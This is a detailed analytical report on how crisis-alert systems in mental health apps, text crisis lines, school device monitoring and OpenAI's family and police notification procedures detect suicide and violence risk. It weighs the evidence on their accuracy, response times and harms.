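Sona's test used 367 of the 600 conversations. The comparison group excluded any conversation with an ambiguous hint or an explicit current crisis, and the 233 conversations left out of the test include most of the material a clinician would find difficult. The full set has 78 conversations with current passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to disappear, and 77 with current self-harm. Sona's classifier is supposed to raise an alert for both, but the test included these conversations only if they also contained active suicidal thoughts. The result is therefore good evidence that the software separates plain statements of suicidal intent from conversations with no current crisis, but it doesn't show how well the software handles the cases in between.

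The choice of comparison group can greatly change a specificity figure. Cerebral, an American telehealth company, built software to detect crisis messages in patients' chats. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) report in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* that its specificity was 12 percent on a first test set and about 97 percent in live use a few months later. The non-crisis messages in the test set came from the week before a patient's crisis, when people tend to sound troubled, while many live messages were about ordinary matters. This made Cerebral's test too hard, unlike Sona's, which was too easy.

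Clinicians at Sona also read the available conversations of participants who had answered item 9 positively or triggered a conversation alert, and found no missed case of active suicidal thoughts. They did not review participants who had done neither, the group a faulty detector would miss. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how many disclosures the software missed.

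### Weekends, and reading only finished conversations

Sona's clinicians covered all 24 hours in phase 2, but only on weekdays. Eleven alerts from eight people arrived at the weekend, when no clinician was on duty. Eight of these alerts came from conversations, making up 16 percent of all conversation alerts. The longest recorded response time is 58 minutes, so the weekend alerts are probably among the 193 with no time recorded. The average of 11.5 minutes therefore describes weekdays. Someone who wrote to Sona on a Saturday had only the pop-up with crisis lines and the chatbot's replies.

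The response time also runs only from detection, which happens after the conversation ends, so it excludes any delay during the conversation. If a person mentions a plan in the first minute and talks for another forty, no clinician can know for at least forty minutes.

Reading each message as it arrives would fix this, but software is worse at that than at judging whole conversations. Byun and colleagues asked models whether a conversation contained a crisis and which turn revealed it. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 70 on the first task and 57 on the second. Another model flagged about a quarter of the turns in which clinicians saw nothing. Models also missed signs of risk. In one set of examples, every model missed the implied history of self-harm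 in "I'm officially 100 days clean today".

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. A service could also combine the two methods by checking each message for plain statements of a plan, which are easier to recognise, and the full transcript for subtler signs.

### Services that reach more people

In *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of a smartphone treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. The 80 participants answered a short survey each week for three months, or six if they had started on the waiting list. The survey produced 12 alerts from 11 people. Study clinicians, who had promised to call within 24 hours, reached all but one person within hours and judged everyone they reached to be at low risk.

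The threshold was higher than Sona's. Participants who felt that life was empty, or wondered whether it was worth living, saw a pop-up with crisis numbers. Only those who thought of death or suicide several times a week, or whose symptoms had become much worse, triggered an alert. Thirty-four people gave at least the milder answer and ten gave the stronger one, so a threshold as low as Sona's would have meant calling more than three times as many people. The trial had also excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts in the previous month.

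Familiarity probably also helped staff reach participants, who had already spoken to a clinician during enrolment and had a coach who phoned and messaged them. The trial cannot separate this effect from that of the participants' lower risk. The one person whom staff could not reach kept using the app. The team eventually withdrew that person from the study because of worsening symptoms and the lack of response, and emailed referrals. The withdrawal was an uncomfortable outcome because it ended the only contact that was working.

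*Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger sets of alerts, also from regular surveys in treatment trials. Among 279 US Navy sailors, 38 of 55 alerts led to contact. Surveys of 69 veterans with depression or suicide risk produced 200 alerts. Clinicians tried to contact the veteran after 125 of them and succeeded 89 times.

Their figures also show that repeat calls were about as likely to succeed as first calls. Staff reached the sailor on the first call in 18 of 55 cases, on the second in 11 of the 36 they tried again, and on the third in 9 of the remaining 25, or roughly one in three each time. With the veterans, each call had a better than even chance, which also did not fall on the second or third try. Yet in 30 of the 36 cases where staff never reached the veteran, they had called only once, sometimes because a mailbox was full or other information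 was reassuring.

The veterans' trial also had a rule for repeat alerts. If a clinician judged someone at low risk on the first call, that week's answers became the person's baseline, and later alerts led to another call only if the answers got worse or the clinician saw another reason to call. This rule is largely why 75 alerts did not lead to a call. Of the 89 contacts, clinicians rated 83 as low acute risk, 5 as intermediate and 1 as high.

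Ordinary clinics respond more slowly. Chong, Hickie and colleagues (2024), in *A Digital Approach for Addressing Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors*, followed an alert system in Australian youth mental health services for five years. When a young person's answers passed a high threshold, a red triangle appeared beside their name on the clinician's dashboard. Of 2,021 people, 226 triggered a total of 292 alerts. Clinicians resolved 222 of them, after a median of 1.9 days and a maximum of nearly 51 days, and left 70 open. The services were not required to resolve alerts, and they told young people that staff monitored the platform only during clinic hours.

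Staff marked 20 of the resolved alerts "unable to contact" and recorded some help in the other 202. That help included 134 safety plans, far more than Sona's 16 from a similar number of alerts. A slower service whose patients are waiting for an appointment can evidently do more with each alert than a fast one calling strangers, though staff also had more reason to make a plan because the young people had higher scores.

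| Service | People | Alerts per 100 people | Alerts followed by contact | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sona, phase 1 | 624 | 13 on joining | 31% | Mean 11 minutes |
| Sona, phase 2 | 650 | 44 in 30 days | 35% | Mean 11.5 minutes, for a third of alerts |
| Body dysmorphic disorder app | 80 | 15 in 3 to 6 months | 92% | Within hours |
| Sailors | 279 | 20 in 12 weeks | 69% | Staff checked on working days |
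| Veterans | 69 | 290 in about 14 weeks | 71% of those followed up | Staff checked on working days |
| Australian youth services | 2,021 | 14 over five years | At most 69% | Median 1.9 days |

These services differ too much in thresholds, populations and periods to be ranked from the table. Sona responded fastest but had the lowest contact rate, probably because its staff had the weakest relationship with the people they were calling.

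### Very strict thresholds

Some research teams that survey people several times a day set the alert threshold so high that it almost never triggers. In *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*, 50 young people answered three surveys a day for four weeks, and an urge rated 9 or 10 out of 10 triggered a call. This happened once in 3,369 surveys, and that person turned out to be at low risk. Other participants might have been in trouble without triggering a call, and the study recorded one psychiatric admission during the month. Staff also spent about ten minutes a day per participant reading answers and texting, plus ten more on records. That is over nine hours per person, far more staff time than an app with thousands of users could provide.

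*Initial Development of a Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Test for Intensive Longitudinal Assessment* used a similar rule, with alerts for intent above 8 out of 10, a plan for that day or an actual attempt. The rule produced four alerts in the study, and a team member phoned after each. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of such studies, describes one in which staff read the answers twice a day and contacted 32 percent of the adolescents within four weeks. In another, under 1 percent of responses met the criteria for a call. A third team also phoned anyone who had sent no data for 72 hours, whereas none of Sona's triggers treats missing data as a sign of risk.

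### Reordering the queue at text crisis lines

People who contact a crisis line are already waiting for a reply, so the line doesn't have to find them. Software can help by deciding who gets a reply first.

Crisis Text Line, an American service in which volunteers answer text messages, began in 2013 with a list of 50 words, including "die" and "cut". Anyone who used one of these words in their opening messages moved to the top of the queue. According to its *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed "I am walking towards the bridge". In a test on 45,000 new conversations, a model trained on counsellors' ratings of past conversations reduced false alarms by 52 percent and the number of missed cases by 13 percent.

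Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later version that identified 86 percent of people at severe imminent risk. In December 2017, after a viral post brought record numbers to the service, the system moved someone who had just taken an overdose to the front of the queue. A counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour. The organisation said it could now serve 94 percent of high-risk texters in under five minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a fall in the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3.

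These are the organisation's own figures, and neither post reports the effect on everyone else's wait. The 14 percent whom the model missed would have stayed in the ordinary queue, with more people ahead of them than before. At that time the model also used only the opening messages, so someone who first wrote about a quarrel at home and mentioned an overdose later would not have moved up.

Cerebral's system works on the same principle, but with staff crisis specialists instead of volunteers. In October 2022 it screened 102,471 messages, of which about 0.55 percent were real crises. About two-thirds of its alerts were correct, which implies nearly 800 alerts that month, or about 25 a day. The daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's triage was 8 to 13 minutes, nearly all of it before the alert appeared in Slack. The paper, some of whose authors work for Cerebral, compares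 this with more than nine hours before the system was introduced. But the nine-hour figure is an average response time to chat messages, while the newer one covers only the time until a specialist has looked at the alert, which may be well before anyone replies to the patient.

The best check on such claims comes from ReachOut, an Australian online forum for young people. Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019), in *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, added software that sorted posts into green, amber, red and crisis. The median time before a moderator answered a crisis post fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 29 minutes. After the researchers allowed for how busy the forum was and how many moderators were online, the software made a clear difference to reply times for green, amber and red posts but not for crisis posts. Crisis posts were the rarest, with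 739 in more than five years, so the study could have missed a real effect. About 81 percent of crisis posts got a reply both before and after the software was added.

Reordering could have left less urgent posts without replies, but the share of amber posts with a reply rose from 65 percent before the launch to 77 percent, based on the paper's counts of 5,322 replies to 6,955 posts. The paper reports a fall of five percentage points, but this seems to be an arithmetic mistake.

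### Whether the calls help

Of the 133 people who first screened positive, 83 answered the questionnaire again thirty days after joining phase 2, and 45 of them scored zero on item 9. The other 50 never answered it a second time. Glasner and colleagues do not claim that the clinicians' calls worked, and the study cannot show whether they did, because everyone got the same response and there was no comparison group. Clinicians reached fewer than half of the people they called, and people who report suicidal thoughts on one day often feel better a month later.

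Comparing the people staff reached with those they missed would not solve the problem, because people who answer calls from unknown numbers may differ in many ways from those who don't. The warning that a clinician might call could also have led some people to choose "not at all". Estimating how many did so would require a second group who answered the same question without the warning, which a single-arm study lacks.

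No service of this size could run a trial large enough to detect fewer suicide attempts, but a company could test ways of reaching people. It could randomly assign flagged users to receive either a phone call first or a text or chatbot question first, and still phone anyone who did not reply. To detect a rise in the contact rate from 42 to 52 percent, it would need about 390 flagged people in each of the two groups. About 3,000 users like those in phase 2 would supply that many in a month.

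## School monitoring of students' devices

Pupils rarely have a say over the monitoring software on their school laptops, unlike people who choose to install a mental health chatbot. In Neosho, a district in south-west Missouri, parents consent to monitoring by signing the form that lets their child use the laptop, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) summarises a New York Times investigation, which estimated that almost half of American schoolchildren use school devices with software that monitors for signs of self-harm or suicide.

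O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, analysed the websites of 14 companies that sell software for monitoring students online. Twelve advertised monitoring at all hours, in and out of school, and ten advertised AI that flags students' activity. Only six described a team of people who check the flags. Two offered crisis response by their own staff, who may call the police.

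### From typing to a phone call

About 1,500 school districts use Gaggle, which scans emails, documents, chats and calendar entries in students' school accounts. In its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, Gaggle tells parents in one answer that it does not monitor web browsers and in another that it monitors browsing in Safari, Edge and Chrome, so a parent could not tell from these answers whether a child's searches are covered.

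When the software flags an item, a Gaggle reviewer reads it along with the surrounding text. If the reviewer sees possible harm, a second reviewer decides how urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school about concerning items and phones the school's emergency contacts about an immediate threat. If the contacts don't respond after three attempts and the child's life appears to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the local police for a welfare check. Gaggle says it responds to the most serious incidents in around 15 minutes, which presumably doesn't include the time until someone reaches the student.

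GoGuardian Beacon sorts alerts into five "phases", which GoGuardian's *Alert Phases* defines.

| Phase | What sets it off | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Active Planning | Signs that a student is planning self-harm | Company staff review it and phone the school, if the school has the 24/7 service |
| Suicide Ideation | Writing "I want to die", for example | Notification to school staff |
| Self Harm | Signs of wanting to injure oneself | Notification to school staff |
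| Help & Support | Looking for a hotline or support forum | Notification to school staff |
| Suicide Research | Looking up statistics for a class, for example | Notification to school staff |

GoGuardian's *24/7 Escalation List* describes how the company phones a school's contacts about an alert. A company specialist calls the first person on the current shift, leaves a voicemail if nobody answers, tries again a minute later and then moves down the list. The final contact, the "Last Responder", must be reachable day and night. If that person doesn't answer either, everyone on the list receives a voicemail and an email, so the alert goes back to people who have already missed a call. A school can also save a schedule with gaps, during which even an Active Planning alert goes out only by email and text. A sleeping counsellor may not see those messages until morning.

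GoGuardian's specialists never call parents. The school has to do that, so it needs access to working phone numbers at any hour. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) describes a Friday evening when a Texas principal received an alert while the student information system was down. He, his assistant principal and the police chief raced to the school for the paper copy of the parents' contact details and reached the mother in time.

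Districts often ask the police to check on students after hours. Gaggle has described its optional after-hours service in two ways. In one, Gaggle notifies the local authorities, who decide whether to make a welfare check. In the other, Gaggle's crisis counsellors phone the parent, and school staff hear about it the next school day. A district should find out which version it is buying, because the first may bring a police officer to the student's home.

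Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, checks with the student before it alerts staff. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how the chatbot asks whether it was right to think the student is at risk of serious harm. If the student says yes and confirms a severe problem, the software asks about severity, gives a hotline number, starts a safety plan and notifies the school. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. Asking the student first filters out many misunderstandings, but a frightened student who denies a real plan could wait up to a day for that review. The check would also be hard to add to software like Gaggle's, which reads messages that students wrote to someone else.

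### Counting lives saved

Gaggle publishes more figures than most of its competitors. The table combines figures from its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) and its press release (Gaggle, 2025).

| 2024–25 school year | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 6.9 billion | |
| Items a person reviewed | 8.7 million | 1 in 790 |
| Incidents sent to districts | 482,203 | 1 in 18 |
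| Emergency calls | 26,855 | 1 in 18 |
| "Lives saved" | 1,088 | 1 in 25 |

Without human review, districts would have received 18 times as many alerts. Critics cited in *Beyond the Classroom* say that low-paid contract reviewers are expected to handle hundreds of incidents an hour, which would leave less than 20 seconds for each.

The 1,408 lives that Gaggle counted as saved in 2020–21 (last row) were students it described as attempting or planning suicide. Most of them would probably have survived without an alert, and Gaggle has no comparison group to show how many would have died, so the figure is not an estimate of deaths prevented.

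GoGuardian's equivalent claim is weaker. In a September 2025 press release, the company said Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020 (GoGuardian, 2025). According to the footnote, alerts had notified schools of 18,623 students at risk. The company therefore counted every flagged student as protected from harm, including any who were never in danger or whom nobody contacted.

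One study of Beacon, the 2025 preprint *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, does have a comparison group. It compared 65 counties where schools had used Beacon continuously with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4 percent lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained after adjustment for demographics and region. According to the preprint, causal conclusions are limited. GoGuardian probably took part in the study, since it wrote "We analyzed" in its own summary (GoGuardian, 2025).

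The effect is suspiciously large. If half the young people in those counties attended schools with Beacon, it would have had to prevent more than half of those students' suicides to lower the county rate by that much. Districts that kept paying for Beacon through the pandemic may also have kept more counsellors. A county's suicide rate also includes young people who have left school. A comparison of districts that started using Beacon at different times, counting only deaths among their own students, would be more convincing.

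Vendors also cite their users' opinions. For Gaggle's *Guardian Angel or Big Brother?*, the EdWeek Research Center surveyed 932 educators in 2022, 209 of them Gaggle customers. The median Gaggle customer said that 15 percent of alerts were false, and the median user of other products said 20 percent. Both groups put the share of missed cases at zero, but schools seldom learn about students the software missed, so that answer has little value.

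The same survey asked how many suicides the software had prevented in the past two years, and the median answer was one for every 200 students, which can't be right. Neosho has about 4,700 students and lost an average of two a year to suicide between 2014 and 2018, according to EdSurge's *This Technology Helps School Counselors Better Support Student Mental Health* (2022). That was well above the national average. At the survey's rate, the software would have prevented about 23 suicides there in two years, nearly six times the number that occurred without it. The respondents were probably counting students they had worried about.

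### What district records contain

Outsiders can check the companies' false-alarm rates only if a school keeps its own records, the Associated Press noted in a story carried by MarketBeat. The news agency obtained such records for Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. Students in one photography class were called to the principal's office over Gaggle's concerns about nudity.

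That is about four times the false-alarm rate that Gaggle's customers reported in the survey. The Lawrence figure is more trustworthy because staff recorded a decision for each alert, whereas survey respondents were estimating. But it comes from one district, and the alerts covered nudity and other matters as well as suicide, so it doesn't give the predictive value of a suicide alert. The tool was right a third of the time, far more often than the health-record models, but Lawrence officials counted an alert as right if it raised any real concern, which is a much easier test than predicting a suicide attempt.

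An investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*, *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, found that Gaggle alerts in Vancouver, Washington, concerned nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10 percent of enrolment. At one arts school, the share was about one in four. A rate of 10 percent is not implausible, since 11.7 percent of Missouri students surveyed in 2024 said they had seriously considered suicide. But nobody has checked whether the students Gaggle flagged are the ones who would report suicidal thoughts in a survey.

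Schools can also receive more alerts than anyone could read. New Franklin, a Missouri district of about 400 students, uses the free version of a tool called Bark, which has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, or at least 500 per student. A consulting technology director there gives priority to students who trigger alerts repeatedly, which in practice serves as the district's own threshold.

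### Interviews and policy analysis

RAND, a research organisation, interviewed school staff and health care providers. According to K-12 Dive, they described cases in which software identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would have missed. These accounts are the best independent evidence that the tools sometimes work, but interviews cannot show how often that happens or how many alerts staff reviewed for each such case. RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

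The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, argues that schools should have mental health staff, a response plan and rules on student data in place before they buy monitoring software. Its report says that identifying a student at risk will "at best, lead to no results" if the school has no help to offer (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software*, 2022). This is a policy argument and the report did not measure outcomes, but it fits the results from REACH VET and the Vanderbilt trial, where much depended on what clinicians did after a flag.

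In 2023 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed pages that GoGuardian's software had flagged. RAND researchers, writing in Time, cite the finding that monitoring programs consistently flag content about race, gender and sexual orientation, with examples including Malcolm X and the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. These examples are good evidence of the kinds of mistake the software makes, but calculating a false-alarm rate would require a count of everything it flagged and of what staff did about it.

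EFF has also written that RAND's study shows AI monitoring may cause more harm than good, which is a stronger claim than RAND made. EFF's observation that schools without enough mental health staff often pass alerts to the police matches what districts report.

### Counsellors' time in Neosho

The Neosho school district has used GoGuardian products for over a decade. Its Chromebook coordinator told WGBH that alarming searches came up about once a semester (*Software Flags Suicidal Students, Presenting Privacy Dilemma*, 2016). The district adopted Beacon in 2020. By 2024, its director of counselling, Talmage Clubbs, was spending about a quarter of his working hours sorting and answering alerts. Other counsellors were spending about a third of theirs.

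That is equivalent to one full-time post for every three counsellors. Some of the time goes to students who need it, and a counsellor might consider an hour with a suicidal student the best use of the day. Other alerts waste time. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class. Beacon now has a separate phase for such research and ignores it on .edu and .gov sites. Schools can also keep to an alert budget by choosing which phases send notifications.

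Neosho is also GoGuardian's favourite success story. The district went from two suicides a year to none in the four years after it adopted Beacon. Four years without a suicide would have been extremely unlikely if the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, so the rate probably fell. But districts tend to look for help after unusually bad periods, and the rate might have fallen without Beacon. GoGuardian says that Neosho's rate had been 30 times the national average. If so, a district of its size with an average rate would expect about one suicide every 15 years and have a 77 percent chance of none in any four-year period.

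The district had also built a community mental health task force and taught students coping skills. Tracy Clements, who led that work, does not give Beacon all the credit, but she thinks it identifies at-risk students earlier because "kids are more honest with Google". She now works for GoGuardian, according to the company's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools* (2024).

### Two police visits at night

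The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* opens with two cases. In one, a 16-year-old in Neosho texted a friend during the night that she planned to overdose. Beacon sent the message to the school's head counsellor, who passed it to the police. An officer woke the girl's mother before dawn. The girl had already taken pills, and they rushed her to hospital.

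Monitoring software flagged a 17-year-old in Fairfield County, Connecticut, as at urgent risk because of something she had typed, which came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her parents missed a call to their landline at around midnight, and fifteen minutes later three police officers came to the door and asked to see her. It took them a few minutes to decide that she was in no danger. Her father said, "It's not like they sent a social worker," and her mother called it one of the worst experiences of her daughter's life.

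The two schools responded in much the same way to what looked like the same kind of alert. If Neosho's counsellor had waited until morning, the girl might have died. The mistake in Connecticut was reversible, but it frightened a family and brought armed officers into a home at night, where a misunderstanding can turn dangerous.

These two cases can't settle whether saving one life justifies frightening other families, because nobody has published how often such police visits find a student in danger. If 20 of every 100 visits found a student in the Neosho girl's situation, most people would keep sending the police. If only one did, many would want the school to try harder to reach a parent first. The stories also don't count the students at risk who typed nothing on a school device, whom no alert threshold would have caught. Even in Neosho, the friend who received the text might have raised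 the alarm, so the software may have saved the girl's life or only brought help a few minutes sooner.

The cases are more useful for examining how alerts are handled. In Neosho, the student had stated a plan for that night, so an immediate visit was clearly right. In Connecticut, the police arrived after one reported call to a landline. Further calls, including to a mobile phone, would have taken a few minutes, and someone who read the whole passage might have recognised it as a poem. A school could keep the same alert threshold and still set stricter criteria for a police visit.

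Most police visits probably begin with the school, but the companies request some too. Gaggle says it contacts the authorities in about 0.41 percent of incidents. If that share held in 2024–25, it made about 2,000 such requests that year.

### What a flag can cost a student

A flag can expose something a student had told only a friend. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, 18 percent of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. That figure overstates the share of students outed, because several students may have the same friend in mind. But in Gaggle's own survey of educators, 11 percent of its customers agreed that the software endangers LGBTQ students by outing them, as did 14 percent of those using other products. In early 2023 Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

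Alerts also lead to punishment, although Gaggle says its product is not for discipline. The policy group found that 55 percent of LGBTQ+ students had been in trouble over flagged activity or knew someone who had, compared with 41 percent of other students. RAND's interviewees described schools using alerts to discipline students. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) discusses a student whose school punished them over an email draft written off campus.

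The records themselves are sensitive. When reporters asked the Vancouver district for information about its alerts, officials accidentally sent links to screenshots that had no password protection. Some of the screenshots described suicide attempts, The Independent reported.

The Future of Privacy Forum warns that students who expect to be monitored may hesitate to search for help on a school device. They have some reason to hesitate, since looking up a hotline can notify staff under Beacon's Help & Support phase. Students with their own phones can search there instead. O'Daffer and Bloss point out that students who have only a school device are the most heavily monitored, so poorer students face both more false alarms and a harder choice about whether to look for help.

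### "It is hard to switch it off"

Clubbs gave the usual reply to these objections when he said that Neosho keeps the software running even in summer because somebody could die if the district switched it off. The Connecticut counsellor similarly felt she had to call the police, because she could not have forgiven herself if the girl had been in danger.

The reply is persuasive, given RAND's cases and the girl in Neosho, but less so as a reason to change nothing. It would justify any threshold, however low, and it leaves out the students counsellors could have seen in the hours they spent on alerts. A counsellor who ignores a true alert is easy to blame, while nobody can trace a death to a conversation that a counsellor was too busy to have. This pushes schools towards more monitoring, whether or not it does more good than harm.

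The Lawrence school district paid Gaggle $53,000 for the 2024–25 school year, then switched to ManagedMethods, which the superintendent said would save about $35,000 a year. Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that she did not answer a follow-up question about how the two products compare. Because a missed alert can lead to a student's death, how many true cases each product catches ought to matter more than its price.

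Districts could collect some of this information themselves by recording, for each alert, whether it raised a real concern, how long staff spent on it and whether the student was already getting help. After a term, they would know which categories of alert are triggered mostly by homework and could turn off those notifications while keeping the most serious ones. A large district could introduce the software in randomly chosen schools first and compare how many students each group of schools newly connects with care, since suicides are too rare for a useful comparison.

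Device monitoring should also be compared with other uses of the same staff. Keith Herman, an educational psychologist at the University of Missouri, and his colleagues have developed a system in which students answer a survey and the school follows up with those who may be struggling. Students are asked directly, while counsellors are at work, though some will hide their distress. Many rural schools would have too few local therapists for the students they refer after either kind of screening.

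## AI companies' alerts to families, friends and police

A company that runs a general chatbot may have only an email address for an adult user, whereas a school knows which student uses each laptop and usually has a parent's phone number. Under OpenAI's published procedures, staff alert a parent or a friend the user has chosen when the risk is self-harm, and can alert the police when the risk is violence against other people. The procedures don't include phoning the user, which Sona's clinicians do.

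### A short notice without the chat

Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. If software and trained reviewers find signs of acute distress in the teenager's conversations, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes these alerts as rare. Parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

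In May 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to adults with Trusted Contact, which works in five steps:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it.
2. Later, monitoring software flags a conversation in which the user seems to be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
3. ChatGPT shows the user a message that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
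4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a brief notice. It explains only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so.

The user therefore learns of a possible alert before any person has reviewed the flag. That gives them a chance to call their contact first, but some users will be warned about flags that reviewers later dismiss. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI does not explain whether doing so would stop an alert already under review.

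The last step, notifying the contact, falls short of a good written protocol. The notice goes to one person with no backup, and OpenAI describes no second attempt if that person is asleep or has changed their number. Finishing the review in an hour helps little if the contact doesn't read the notice until morning. The notice also leaves out whether the user mentioned a plan or a time, so the contact can't judge how soon to call. OpenAI could convey the urgency without revealing any of the chat by having reviewers choose between two notices, one asking the contact to check in and one asking them to call at once.

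### More than a million people a week

OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied that share to the 900 million users the company cites and got 1.35 million people a week. That is about 8,000 an hour. The same person may be counted again the following week.

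No company could respond to all of these users as a clinic would. Giving each one half an hour of a clinician's time would take 675,000 hours a week, the work of nearly 17,000 full-time staff. Even spending ten minutes reading each case would take about 5,600 full-time reviewers. A team of 50 reviewers doing nothing else for 40 hours a week could read 12,000 cases, fewer than one in 100 of these users. OpenAI can limit the work by reviewing self-harm flags only where it has someone to notify. But if many people enrolled, a small team could review each flag within an hour only if the threshold were well above "explicit indicators".

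False flags would add to the load. If software caught 90 percent of the 1.35 million and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 9 million by mistake. Only 12 percent of its flags would be right.

Very few of the people flagged correctly would die by suicide that week. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the average world rate, about 1,500 would do so in a week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs to the chatbot, which is unlikely, they would be about one in 900 of the users who showed such signs that week. A friend's call may still be worth making, but a friend who receives a serious-sounding notice every fortnight, and each time hears that everything is fine, will presumably develop alert fatigue and stop calling.

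### When the threat is to someone else

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of users who write that they want to hurt themselves and to steer them towards help. When someone seems to be planning to hurt others, the conversation goes to a human reviewer, who can report an imminent threat to the police. The Chinese commentary *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (虎嗅网, 2026) says that OpenAI does not report self-harm to the police.

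The violence route has more stages. Software, including language models, scans content and behaviour and passes what it flags to trained staff. They read the surrounding conversation, look for patterns over time, and then dismiss the flag, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. In the small share of cases that are investigated further, staff rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health experts help with the difficult ones. If staff conclude that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI handles most enforcement, including bans for violence, directly with the user, who can appeal to have the account restored, although an appeal cannot withdraw a report already made to the police.

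| | Adult, self-harm | Linked teenager, self-harm | Violence to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | One chosen adult | Linked parent | Police, in a few cases |
| Did the user agree beforehand? | Yes, by naming the contact | The accounts are linked | Only through the terms of service |
| What they receive | A general reason, no chat | What the parent needs to help | In two known cases, the user's own messages |

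A police visit calls for a stricter threshold than a text to a friend, but a missed attack can kill several people who never used the chatbot, so it is unclear how strict the threshold should be. The two routes also overlap, because a person may plan to kill someone else and then themselves. In that case, OpenAI's rules base the decision on the threat to the other person.

The alert routes for teenagers have begun to merge. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI is also working on alerts for when it temporarily pauses a teenager's account because of repeated talk of violence.

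### The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025

In February 2026 an attacker killed people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 26 February O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain what the company had known. Its software had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and staff had reviewed and banned it. They considered telling the police but decided that the conversations fell short of "credible and imminent planning", then the threshold for a referral.

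That decision was disputed inside the company. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios of gun violence. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The software had flagged the conversations and employees had reviewed them, so the protocol failed at the decision on whether to alert the police.

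The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. When a company's only information about a person comes from their account, a ban cuts off that information along with the person's access, and nobody outside the company learns of the risk.

O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for staff to see a possible risk of imminent violence, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess hard cases. She wrote that under these rules OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses.

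In the letter, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that at least part of the loosening came before the killings. If so, OpenAI evidently did not recheck the accounts it had already banned for violence. Any service that loosens a threshold should apply the new one to its recent closed cases, starting with those where its own reviewers disagreed.

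The old threshold may have been too strict, but this case alone cannot establish that. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a report about violent scenarios typed eight months before the attack. OpenAI also has not published how many similar accounts in 2025 belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Sending them all to the police would have been an easy choice if there were ten, but 10,000 would have given police forces in Canada and elsewhere a serious triage problem.

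### An arrest in Florida

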